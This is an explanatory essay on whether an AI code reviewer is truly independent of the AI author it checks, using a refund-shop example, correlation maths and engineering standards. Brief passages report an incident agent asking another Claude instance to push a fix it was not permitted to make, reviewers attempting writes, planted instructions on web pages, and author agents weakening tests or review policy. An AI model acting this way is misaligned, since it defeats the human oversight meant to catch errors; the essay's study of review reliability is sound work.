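# Does an AI reviewer stay independent when it shares a workspace with the AI it reviews?

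## What an AI reviewer does and what independence would mean

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. It began as a formal procedure in 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM introduced inspections with fixed roles and a meeting. He reported that they could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the practice developed from there, through the patches that open-source programmers mailed to one another in the 1990s, to today's web tools, on which most projects require a peer's approval for every change.

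For most of that history the author and the reviewer were two people. Now the author is often an AI system, and increasingly the reviewer is too. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Claude also does most of the reviewing. An AI author and an AI reviewer may run on the same model, open the same files and follow the same written instructions. The question is whether the review is then still an independent check.

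### One change from request to merge

In this field, a model usually means a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text that takes in text and produces text in response. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can open files, run commands and act on the results. The context is the text a model has available when it answers, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and the conversation so far. Its only other source of information is what it learned in training. A session is one continuous conversation, and a fresh session starts without any of the conversation that produced the work.

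A repository stores a project's files and the history of their changes. A pull request is a proposal to add a set of changes to the main version of those files, and merging it means accepting it. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a file in the repository that agents load as standing instructions.

Suppose an online shop wants to offer partial refunds. An engineer describes the feature to a coding agent, the author model. The agent loads the repository's instruction file, opens the payment code, writes sixty new lines and three tests, runs the tests until they pass, and opens a pull request. The pull request starts a second agent, the reviewer, in a fresh session. The reviewer loads the same instruction file, reads the changed lines and the code they connect to, and comments that nothing stops a refund from exceeding the purchase. The author model adds the missing check.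 The reviewer reads the change again, finds no further fault and approves it. The repository requires passing tests and one approval, so the change merges, and by the afternoon the shop is using it to pay refunds, although no person has read the code.

The shared workspace is everything that both the reviewer and the AI it reviews can read or change, including the files and tests, the instruction file, any stored notes, the tools, and any text they fetch from outside.

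Working systems follow the same path. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real pull request at Anthropic. A documentation page had led a customer to think, wrongly, that a certain access key could retrieve usage data. A product manager asked an agent whether a fix was under way, and the agent opened a pull request to correct the page. An AI review found no blocking problems, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed an automated approval step called Claude Approvals and merged that evening. The team writes a policy file, kept in the repository, that sets which changes Claude Approvals may let through.

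The process Wang describes has more layers. Before a pull request is opened, the author model runs the tests and a second agent reads the change in a fresh session. Afterwards, several agents look for bugs in parallel while others vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. A classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, then determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

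### Finished work and single actions

The reviewer in the refund story judged finished work, so it could examine the whole change without rushing. Other reviews happen while the author model is still working. Suppose the agent, halfway through the refund feature, tries to delete the shop's test database and rebuild it. Another AI system can examine that command and allow or block it before it runs. Anthropic made this kind of check the default for many of its users, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) uses one with its coding agent, Codex.

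A reviewer of finished work has to decide whether the refund code is correct. A reviewer of single actions has to decide whether a command is safe and within what the user asked for, and the command may be harmless even though the code around it is wrong. A company that runs both kinds of review may therefore still have only one check on whether its refunds come out right. The two reviewers' mistakes also differ in how far they can be undone. A team can usually undo a bad merge, though not the harm done in the meantime, but nobody can take back a password that an agent has posted on a public site.

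### Independent errors

Two events are independent, in probability theory, when the occurrence of one does not change the chance of the other. Applied to an author and a reviewer, that gives

P(both fail) = P(author fails) × P(reviewer fails).

The author model fails on a task when its change contains a fault. The reviewer fails on a task when it would let such a fault through, even when the author model's change has none, because the reviewer needs a result on every task.

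Suppose the author model fails on 10% of tasks and the reviewer on 20%. If their errors are independent, both fail on 2% of tasks (0.10 × 0.20). Out of 1,000 pull requests, 100 contain a fault. The reviewer stops 80 of them, and 20 reach customers. The reviewer's miss rate, the share of real faults it lets through, is 20%, the same as its failure rate across all tasks.

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and the rates alone don't show whether they are. With the same rates of 10% for the author model and 20% for the reviewer, both could fail on anywhere from 0 to 10% of tasks. The overlap is 0 if the reviewer is right on every task the author model gets wrong, which would be better than independence. It is 10% if the reviewer fails on all of those tasks. The review then catches none of the author model's errors, even though the reviewer would still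 be right 80% of the time when tested on all tasks.

### Three things that people call independence

People who call a review independent may mean that a separate reviewer did it, that the reviewer had different information, or that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the author's. Multiplying the author's and reviewer's error rates is justified only if their errors are unrelated.

Separateness is the kind of independence that is easiest to arrange and easiest to mistake for the other kinds. In *AI is approving our pull requests*, the customer-service software company Intercom says it splits each review into small jobs, such as checking the logic or comparing the change with its stated purpose, and gives each to an "independent" sub-agent. "Independent" here means that each sub-agent has its own job. Clinton makes a stronger claim in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development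 lifecycle*. He prefers several narrow review agents to one large one, partly because "they do not share biases and blindspots". He offers no measurements to support this, and giving agents different jobs doesn't guarantee it, because agents that run on the same model share the same training. The blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, makes this objection to the Claude Code team's process, in which every AI reviewer is Claude.

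A company can still benefit from separate agents by giving them different permissions, so that the one that writes a fix cannot also release it. Even this takes care, as Clinton learned when an incident-handling agent that wasn't allowed to change code messaged another Claude instance that was, asking it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt.

A fresh session hides the author model's reasoning from the reviewer, along with anything the engineer and the author model talked each other into, but the reviewer still shares their workspace. *AI in the PR review loop*, Anthropic's guide to setting up such reviews, lists an up-to-date CLAUDE.md file from the building stage among its prerequisites, so the author model and the reviewer start from the same standing instructions by design. The reviewer needs the project's rules because it cannot tell a violation from a convention without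 them.

The shop's instruction file contains the line "all amounts are in cents". That is true of every table in the database except an old one for gift cards, which holds whole dollars. The author model's code follows the line, so a customer who returns a $40 purchase made with a gift card gets 40 cents. The reviewer is a separate agent that works in a fresh session and has seen none of the author model's reasoning. It compares the code with the line, finds that they agree, and approves the code. The false line is a common cause, meaning one fault that makes both the author model and the reviewer fail. Using another company's model as the reviewer would not by itself have helped, because that model would have loaded the same file.

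An invented example shows how often errors in a shared instruction file can make both models fail on the same task. In this example, false lines in the file affect 50 of 1,000 tasks, and both models fail on all 50. On the other 950 tasks, the author model fails 50 times and the reviewer 150 times. These failures are independent, so both models fail on about 8 of the 950 tasks by chance (50 × 150 ÷ 950).

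| Out of 1,000 tasks | Independent errors | False lines in the shared file |
|---|---|---|
| Author model fails | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer fails | 200 | 200 |
| Both fail | 20 | about 58 |
| Faults the reviewer stops | 80 | about 42 |
| Miss rate | 20% | about 58% |

The first two rows are identical. Anyone who tested the author model and the reviewer separately would find nothing wrong with either and would expect 20 faults to get through, but 58 do.

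A model that rereads its own work in the same session can still catch a slip, even though it is neither a separate reviewer nor a differently informed one. Chance plays a part in what a model writes, so it may not make the same slip twice. How often the writer and reviewer make the same error therefore depends on the kind of error. Human review never guaranteed independence either. Two engineers who learned the payment system from the same wrong page would also have approved the 40-cent refund.

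### Why the question matters now

The question is how often a reviewer misses a fault that the author model in the same workspace has already missed, and what a team would have to separate to lower that rate. When AI reviewers only left comments, a wrong answer did little harm because a person still had to approve the change. When Anthropic announced its review tool in March 2026, in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, it still reserved approval for people. By November it was offering Claude Approvals. That same month, PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, was letting an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

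GreenLight follows a system at Meta called RADAR. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Some of those came from bots whose changes need no human review if they pass every automated check.

Such companies are still a minority. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. So most teams still use an AI reviewer in addition to a human one, and they have to decide whether they can stop using the human reviewer.

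One argument for dropping human review is that it was never very good. *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that before the web-hosting company Vercel changed its rules, people had approved over half of its pull requests without comment. That is a fair point about quality, but it doesn't address independence. Consider a hurried engineer who misses half of all faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the author model's. In the shop with the false instruction file, that engineer lets through 50 of the 100 faults and the AI reviewer about 58, although the engineer is a far worse reviewer in general. Real engineers' misses may be less independent, because people skim code that looks tidy and models write tidy code.

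A team that plans to have people review only its riskier changes can't count on that review happening. Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a client team that had come to need only an AI tool's approval to merge code. The team had agreed to keep asking for a human reviewer on riskier changes, but it mostly stopped doing so within a few weeks.

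Companies that let AI approve changes tend to defend the practice with revert rates, the share of merged changes that they later had to undo. Wang, Intercom, and Adams and colleagues all report them. A revert rate is useful, but it depends on the difficulty of the changes and the skill of the author model as well as the quality of the review. RADAR, for example, accepts only changes that already look low-risk, so few of them would probably be reverted even if its AI reviewer approved everything.

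## Listing what the author and the reviewer share

A team can begin to assess how independent its AI review is by listing everything the author model and the reviewer share. An item is a possible common cause if one fault in it could both cause an error in the work and keep the reviewer from noticing that error. Sharing anything else does the review no harm. For example, if both of the online shop's models run on the same server, an outage stops them both but doesn't let a bad refund through. The false line about cents in the instruction file, by contrast, is a common cause.

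A team usually has to make this list itself, because descriptions of AI systems rarely include one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 published artifacts on AI agents. Many mentioned tests, critics or reviewers, but only four made it clear that the checker was independent of the agent it checked.

### Seven items and how each can fail

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Suppose the shop's payment provider changed its refund function last month, so that it no longer rejects duplicate requests. A model trained before the change writes code that relies on the old behaviour. A reviewer that runs on the same model learned the same behaviour, so it finds nothing wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes two models from one family as "two samples from the same prior", meaning that both start from the same learned expectations.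 Another company's model may have the same gap if it learned from the same public documentation. Such gaps are hard to spot because a failure that every model shares looks like agreement, as the Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out. The list should also record which models ran. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) could not assess shared failures in its large dataset, partly because the data did not identify the models.

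A reviewer that reads the engineer's conversation with the author model can pick up a wrong diagnosis from it. Suppose a customer receives two refunds for one purchase, and the engineer and the author model conclude that the customer clicked twice. The author model disables the button after the first click, but the real cause is a server that repeats any request that times out. A reviewer that has read the conversation will probably check whether the button is disabled, and find that it is. One that hasn't read it is more likely to ask why the server accepts a second refund. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues against letting the author's session review its own work, because another pass keeps the same selection of evidence.

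A faulty request misleads even a reviewer that has not seen the conversation. If the engineer asks for refunds "up to the list price" and forgets about discount codes, the code will match the request but refund some customers more than they paid. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes the code while another writes tests from the same written contract, without seeing the code. This keeps the tester from adopting the coder's assumptions, but if the contract is incomplete, both can still miss the same problem. Hiding the request from the reviewer does not generally solve this, because, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues, a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. Most reviews therefore have to share the request, and someone has to check the request separately.

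The reviewer also has to read the code, which carries some of the author model's assumptions. A comment such as "the caller has already checked the amount" can lead the reviewer to skip that check. Tests can mislead it more. If the author model wrongly believes that shipping charges are refundable, it may write a test that requires the refund and code that passes the test. The reviewer then counts the passing test as evidence that the code is correct. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) warns especially about an agent that keeps repairing its own test until the code passes. Among other protections, it recommends keeping some tests hidden from the author model.

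Instruction files get less scrutiny than code, although one bad line can affect every later task. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied 2,870 pull requests involving these files and found that most received little or no review, and that the reviews they did get were superficial. AI increasingly writes the changes to these files, usually alongside other changes, so an author model can submit new code together with the rule the reviewer will use to judge it. The reviewer is unlikely to notice a bad rule. On a benchmark of 1,962 hand-validated concerns about such changes, even the strongest agents raised only 1.3–3.9%. Each agent had the repository as it stood at review time, so missing files do not explain the result.

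Notes that an agent stores between sessions can do the same damage and are even less likely to be read. In UT Austin's *CS 378 Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a course on building software with agents, Emmett Witchel tells students to keep lasting knowledge in the repository instead. UT Austin's *dotfiles bootstrap* slides describe memory files as "unversioned, unreviewed, different on every machine". Moving a note into the repository makes it easier to check, but it also exposes both models to any mistake in it.

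Shared tools can give both models the same false result. Suppose the shop's test command skips slow tests, including the refund tests. The author model and the reviewer both run it and get a pass. Both may also look up the provider's refund rules on the same outdated web page, or on a page where someone has planted instructions for AI models. Adding a human reviewer doesn't always avoid this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that the person may be working from a summary the agent wrote.

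Write access can cause problems even when neither model starts with a false belief. A reviewer that can edit the code may fix a fault wrongly and then approve its own fix, so *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) has the reviewer demonstrate defects but not repair them. The author model's write access matters at least as much, because it may extend to the tests, the reviewer's instructions or the policy that determines which changes need a person. A mistaken edit to any of these can remove the check that would have caught the author model's error. *Between Spark and Silicon* proposes a hardware-design process in which the agent can revise its work and read the feedback but cannot change the acceptance criteria.

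### Song's four dimensions

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) describes four yes-or-no dimensions of independence between the model that produces a piece of work (the artifact) and the model that reviews it.

Context independence means the reviewer has no access to the conversation that produced the artifact, so what it is likely to report depends on the artifact alone. Temporal independence means it reviews the artifact once, with no memory of earlier rounds. Structural independence means it isn't subordinate to the author model in a way that would encourage it to defer. Model independence means it is a different model, typically from another developer, though Song notes that this doesn't guarantee different training data or unrelated errors.

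Song adds information restriction, under which the reviewer receives the artifact without the original request or requirements. This is easily confused with hiding the conversation, and in the first version of the paper Song mislabelled two of the ten kinds of review tested. One was the fresh-session reviewer, which received neither the request nor the conversation, so comparing it with a reviewer in the original session can't show which omission made a difference. A team's list therefore needs separate lines for the request and the conversation.

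The dimensions leave out shared files, shared standing instructions and write access. If the reviewer that approved the 40-cent refund had come from another company, it would have met all four of Song's conditions and still loaded the false line. Strict information restriction would have removed the line, but a reviewer that saw only the code could not have learned that the gift-card table holds whole dollars.

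Song's choice of material probably explains the omission. The experiment found that a different model catches partly different errors. It used self-contained pieces such as a Python function, a tutorial or the script of a talk, so there was no shared repository to account for. Shared files still became a problem, because one reviewer, GPT-5.4, ran through Codex, which can read the files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the list of planted errors, but Song acknowledges that this doesn't rule out access.

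### The older engineering standard

Engineers faced a similar problem with human checkers long before AI agents wrote code. They distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, covers both in its standard 1012. An explanatory annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) defines independent verification and validation (IV&V) by three parameters. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) is much newer, but NASA's *IV&V Overview* still gives the same three.

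Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use their own tools. If separate tools would cost too much, they must test the shared ones for errors that could hide errors in the product. The online shop could do this by adding a refund test that is bound to fail and checking whether the test command reports the failure.

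Under managerial independence, a separate organisation decides what to check, how and when, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. Under financial independence, an organisation outside development controls the checking budget, so the developers can't cut a check short by moving its money.

The annex also notes that when a company checks its own product, the checkers may overlook an error because they use "the same assumptions or development environment that masked the error from the developers". The shared assumptions or environment are effectively a common cause of both oversights. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes an even closer arrangement, in which an embedded team works beside the developers, uses the same checklists and procedures, and attends the same reviews. An AI reviewer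 that works in the author's repository under the author's instruction file has much in common with that team. However, the US Air Force told the council that findings took longer to reach developers when the checkers were further removed from daily work. An AI reviewer can answer quickly from anywhere, so for a software team the larger drawback of distance is probably that the reviewer doesn't know the project's rules.

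*Who Verifies the Builder?* adapts the three parameters to agents. Its reviewer does not share the author model's conversation or reasoning, and the author model's control loop cannot start, configure or stop the reviewer. The paper replaces financial independence with independence of incentive, because a reviewer rewarded whenever a change passes has the same reason as the author model to want it approved.

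The IEEE parameters cover tools and control, which Song's dimensions omit. But they were written for people, on the assumption that a checker who took no part in the development would think differently from the developer. A fresh session of the same model also took no part in writing the code, but it has exactly the same training as the session that wrote it. A team reviewing AI work with AI therefore needs to list the model, from Song's dimensions, as well as the tools and permissions, from the IEEE parameters.

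### A worked inventory

A class in Witchel's course at UT Austin, scheduled for 1 September 2026, covers having one model check another. Its slides, *Models should verify each other*, use a cache bug as an example. A cache stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again, and the program files each result under a label called a key. In the example, several customer organisations, called tenants, share one program, and the key contains a user's ID but not the tenant's. User 7 at one tenant can therefore receive data that belongs to user 7 at another. Someone asks an agent to fix the key. It edits the code, adds a test, sees every test pass and declares the fix correct.

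Witchel's protocol then has a different model review the change. If Codex wrote it, Claude reviews it, and vice versa. A script makes fixed copies of the review instruction, which includes the acceptance criteria, and the diff, a line-by-line record of the change that includes uncommitted edits. The reviewer reads these copies and has read-only access to the repository's current files. It returns numbered findings. The author model must answer each one exactly once and may dispute a finding if it has evidence. In the sample exchange, the reviewer asks for a test in which two tenants have the same user ID, and the author model points to an existing test that does this and fails with the old key. The reviewer checks that reason in the next round. Rounds are limited, and a person decides any serious disagreement that remains.

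The table applies the inventory to this protocol. The faults in the last column are invented.

| Item | What the protocol does | Still shared? | A fault that could get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training data | Uses models from two developers | Partly, where their training data overlap | Both learned a common caching pattern that omits the tenant |
| Conversation | Starts the reviewer fresh | No | None, unless the review instruction repeats the author model's diagnosis |
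| Request | Copies the acceptance criteria for the reviewer | Yes | The criteria cover only the cache, but the search index leaks data too |
| Code and tests | Supplies the recorded diff and access to current files | Yes | The new test gives the two tenants different user IDs, so it passes with the old key |
| Instruction files and stored notes | Relies on the course setup, in which one AGENTS.md serves both models | Yes | A false line: "user IDs are unique across tenants" |
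| Tools and fetched text | Runs both models from the same setup | Largely | The test command skips the tenant tests |
| Write access | Lets only the author model write | No, but the author model can change files the reviewer reads | The author model weakens an existing test |

Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, but in the course setup that file points to AGENTS.md, which Codex also reads, so both models would load the false line in the table. Shared instructions can also help. The file students receive, quoted in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, includes a warning to both models that "agreement the evidence does not support is a failure".

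The request is another weak point, because "Fix the cache key" already contains a diagnosis. Witchel's format lets the reviewer challenge that diagnosis by reporting that the goal or an assumption is wrong. But the reviewer still needs a reason to suspect an error, and in the search-index example the diff would not provide one.

### Why a read-only reviewer still needs a recorded change

The slides describe it as a misunderstanding to think that read-only access makes a recorded copy of the change unnecessary. Read-only access restricts the reviewer, but the author model can keep editing. Suppose the reviewer reads the cache code at 10:00, the author model rewrites it at 10:05, and the approval arrives at 10:10. The approval then appears to cover code that the reviewer never read. A recorded diff shows which version the reviewer read, but it doesn't stop a reviewer with write access from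 changing the repository.

Permissions are a firmer safeguard than instructions. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) asked reviewers to write to disposable repositories. Codex, in read-only mode, tried in all five of its trials and failed each time. Claude had no writing tools and changed nothing in its five trials. These are small tests of particular versions, but they show that a reviewer may well try to write if something in its input asks it to.

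Witchel's protocol gives the reviewer a fixed diff but current versions of the surrounding files, so the reviewer may compare an old change with newer code. Providing a read-only copy of the whole repository at one recorded version would prevent this. *WebAnything* (2026), which rebuilds websites as environments for agents, similarly freezes each candidate before a separate verifier examines it. After any repair, it freezes the new version and repeats the affected checks.

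The reviewer must also receive the entire recorded copy. In simulated tests, Xu and Chen found that an earlier version of their system accepted a clean verdict as a completed review when the reviewer had received only 1% of the material. The repaired version counts incomplete delivery as a failed review.

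## Calculating what a correlated second check is worth

A list of shared items shows where an author model and its reviewer could fail together, but not how much the sharing weakens the review. To calculate that, a team needs both models' failure rates and a measure of how much their failures overlap.

### From a correlation to a miss rate

Phi (φ) is the standard correlation between two yes-or-no records, such as whether each model failed on each task. It is 0 when the failures have no association and positive when the two models tend to fail on the same tasks. In the shop with the false instruction file, out of 1,000 tasks, both models fail on about 58, only the author model fails on 42, only the reviewer fails on 142, and neither fails on 758. Phi weighs the tasks on which the two results match against those on which they differ:

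φ = (58 × 758 − 42 × 142) ÷ √(100 × 900 × 200 × 800) ≈ 0.32

The numbers under the root are the author model's failures and successes, then the reviewer's.

The same definition, rearranged, gives the share of tasks on which both fail. If the author model fails with probability p and the reviewer with probability q, then

P(both fail) = pq + φ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

The first term is the rate at which both models fail if their errors are independent, and the second is what the correlation adds. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.20, the root is 0.12. Suppose phi is 0.39, a value used only for illustration and taken from a study, discussed below, of AI models judging short pieces of text. Both models then fail on 0.02 + 0.39 × 0.12 = 0.067 of tasks, so 6.7% of tasks have a fault that escapes, instead of 2%. The author model makes 100 faults in 1,000 tasks and 67 of them escape, so the reviewer misses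 67% of faults instead of 20%.

| Phi | Both fail | Miss rate | Faults stopped per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 20% | 80 |
| 0.10 | 3.2% | 32% | 68 |
| 0.20 | 4.4% | 44% | 56 |
| 0.39 | 6.7% | 67% | 33 |
| 0.67 | 10.0% | 100% | 0 |

Phi can't go above 0.67 in this example, because the two models can't fail together more often than the author model fails. *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes the top of this range when it warns that the joint miss rate of two correlated checkers "approaches the miss rate of either one alone". Most pairs probably fall short of that. But at a correlation of 0.39, which many people would call moderate, the shop's reviewer already misses more than half of the faults it would otherwise have stopped.

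A team can't safely apply a phi measured on one pair of models to another pair, because its effect depends on the models' failure rates. Suppose a better author model fails on only 1% of tasks, while the reviewer still fails on 20%. The highest possible phi is then about 0.20, where the reviewer stops almost nothing. In the table, the reviewer stopped 56 of 100 faults at the same phi. Anyone who reports a phi should therefore include the miss rate.

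### Hard tasks make failures coincide

Two checks can have correlated errors even if they share no file, conversation or training. The NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why. It analyzes N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides each output.

For any one input to the program, let θ be the share of all the programs that such teams might write that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ × θ, because neither team had any influence on the other. To get the overall chance of a double failure, Eckhardt and Lee average θ² over all the inputs, which gives

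P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average difficulty, and its square is the result you get by assuming independence. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Their illustration uses two coins, each with a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, compared with 0.25 if the tosses were independent. The probability is higher because the coins share a condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

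The gap is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose 90% of the shop's tasks are routine and a coding model fails on 1% of them. The other 10% involve currency conversion, and a model fails on half of those. Its overall failure rate is 5.9%. Two such models both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of tasks, about seven times the 0.35% (0.059²) expected if their errors were independent. When one model fails, the task has an 85% chance of involving currency conversion, so the other model's chance of failing rises from 5.9% to 43%.

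Phi in this example is 0.39, the same as the borrowed value, although the two models share only the tasks. A fresh session or a rule against communication would not lower it.

Eckhardt and Lee point out that failures can be rare without being independent. In one of their hypothetical cases, a single program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five such programs would fail more than 100,000 times less often than one program alone. With the variation in input difficulty they assumed, it fails only about 100 times less often. Redundancy still helps a great deal in this case, but bringing the failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen programs instead of the five needed under independence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a similar pattern for AI authors. Programs by different agents failed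 together on 429 test inputs, compared with the 115 that independence predicts.

In this model, a task's difficulty depends on the process that produces the programs, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity*. For example, currency conversion might be hard for models that learned from thin documentation and easy for an engineer who works with it every day.

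### Checks with different weak spots

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to two parties that work by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for every task, θ_A and θ_B, and a covariance replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when tasks that are hard for one party tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. This version suits an author and a reviewer better than the original, because writing code and finding faults in it are different jobs. θ_A can be the chance that the author model gets a task wrong, and θ_B the chance that the reviewer would miss the fault.

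Suppose the author model and the reviewer each fail on 50% of the tasks in their own hard 10% and 1% of the rest, as in the currency example, but don't necessarily find the same tasks hard. The value of the second check then depends on how many of the author model's hard tasks are also hard for the reviewer.

| Author model's hard tasks that are also hard for the reviewer | Both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 2.5% |
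| Half | 1.3% |
| One in ten | 0.35% |
| None | 0.11% |

If one in ten of the tasks that are hard for one AI is also hard for the other, the covariance is zero and the pair does exactly as well as independent checks would. If no tasks are hard for both, the pair does better. If half are, it lets through nearly four times as many faults as independence would predict, so a partly different reviewer can be a real improvement but still much worse than an independent one.

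Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, because that would require knowing how often each method fails on each kind of task. They thought it more plausible that using different methods would bring some benefit, because exactly the same tasks are unlikely to be hard for both.

Fault finding is easier to measure than programming, because researchers can give many people the same faults. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same mathematics to fault finding. They used an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway-signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and thirty-six tested the programs. The researchers used the share of students who missed each fault to calculate how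 many faults would survive two checks.

| Faults that survive both checks | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One reader and one tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In Program 2, 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers missed one fault, while 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed another. Such differences made the covariance negative, so the mixed pair did better than it would have if their misses had been independent. In Program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still beat two readers or two testers. Testers were worse than readers on average, so replacing the second reader with a weaker but different checker improved the result. The experiment had only sixteen faults and its subjects were students, so the exact percentages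 matter less than the comparison.

Song's experiment provides similar evidence from AI review. Two fresh-session reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7%. The size of that gap is uncertain because Song made the comparison after the fact, the pair behind the 56.7% was among the better combinations, and single runs varied a lot. The three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors.

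### The floor under any number of reviewers

A common cause puts a limit on what extra reviewers can achieve. If it makes the author model and every reviewer fail on a share c of tasks, then

P(all fail) ≥ c,

however many reviewers there are and however good they are at everything else.

In the shop, false lines in the instruction file affect 5% of tasks, so c is 0.05. The author model makes 50 more faults on the other 950 tasks, and the reviewer misses about 16% of those. Suppose the shop adds more reviewers that are just as good as the first. They all load the same file, but their errors on those 950 tasks are independent. The table compares the result with what the shop would expect from multiplying the reviewers' 20% failure rates together.

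| Reviewers | Escaped faults expected, per 1,000 tasks | Escaped faults, per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 58 |
| 2 | 4 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 50 |

The second reviewer stops seven more faults, and the third stops one. Further reviews change nothing. If an engineer instead corrected half of the false lines in the file, so that the rest affected 25 tasks, a single reviewer would let through about 33 faults. Adding reviewers without correcting the file could not bring the number that low.

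The error rate can also hit a floor because the reviewers' training left them all with the same gap. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes answers that must pass several checks in a row, when some wrong answers are more convincing than others. The first check removes the wrong answers that are easy to spot, so those that reach the second are mostly the ones that fool this kind of checker. Each further check therefore removes a smaller share of the remaining wrong answers. Any errors that this kind of checker never catches will survive no matter how many checks are added.

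In Han's example, half of the original answers are wrong, and each check accepts all of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The correlation between two checks' verdicts on wrong answers is 0.3. After one check, 23% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the checks were independent, that share would fall to 0.24% after five checks and about 0.0006% after ten. With the correlation, it is 4.7% after five and 1.8% after ten. These figures are calculated from an assumed spread of difficulty, not measured on a real system, but they show how quickly a forecast that assumes independence can become useless.

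The forecast in this example is right for the first check because the 30% describes how the checker does on this author's wrong answers, so it already includes any tendency of the two to fail together. The 20% failure rate of the shop's reviewer was an average over all tasks, so using it gave a wrong answer even for the first check. Han therefore says that anyone who measures a checker should use the author model's own errors, because a checker can be excellent at finding other errors and poor at finding those. A team that knows its reviewer's miss rate on such errors can predict what one review will catch without phi, but it needs a correlation to predict what a second reviewer would add.

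Extra checks also reject some correct work. Han shows that if a checker rejects different correct answers at different rates, adding checks can eventually lower the share of correct answers among those that pass. This matters most in a system that discards whatever a checker rejects, and less in code review, where the author model or an engineer can usually dispute a bad finding.

### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

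Some teams have several models review the same change and count the approvals. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published for surveys, in which people from the same place tend to give similar answers, converts such a panel into an equivalent number of independent members:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × mean φ)

Here k is the number of reviewers and mean φ is the average correlation over all pairs. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance by k, but averaging correlated votes divides it only by the effective number of reviewers. That number falls from k when mean φ is 0 to 1 when mean φ is 1. For any value in between, it cannot exceed 1 ÷ mean φ, however many reviewers the panel has.

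Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. On the main task, each model read a pair of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and the label that most of them chose counted as correct. Individually, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The mean phi was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. By the same formula, five judges would have an effective number of 1.95, and adding more similar judges without limit would raise it only to about 2.6.

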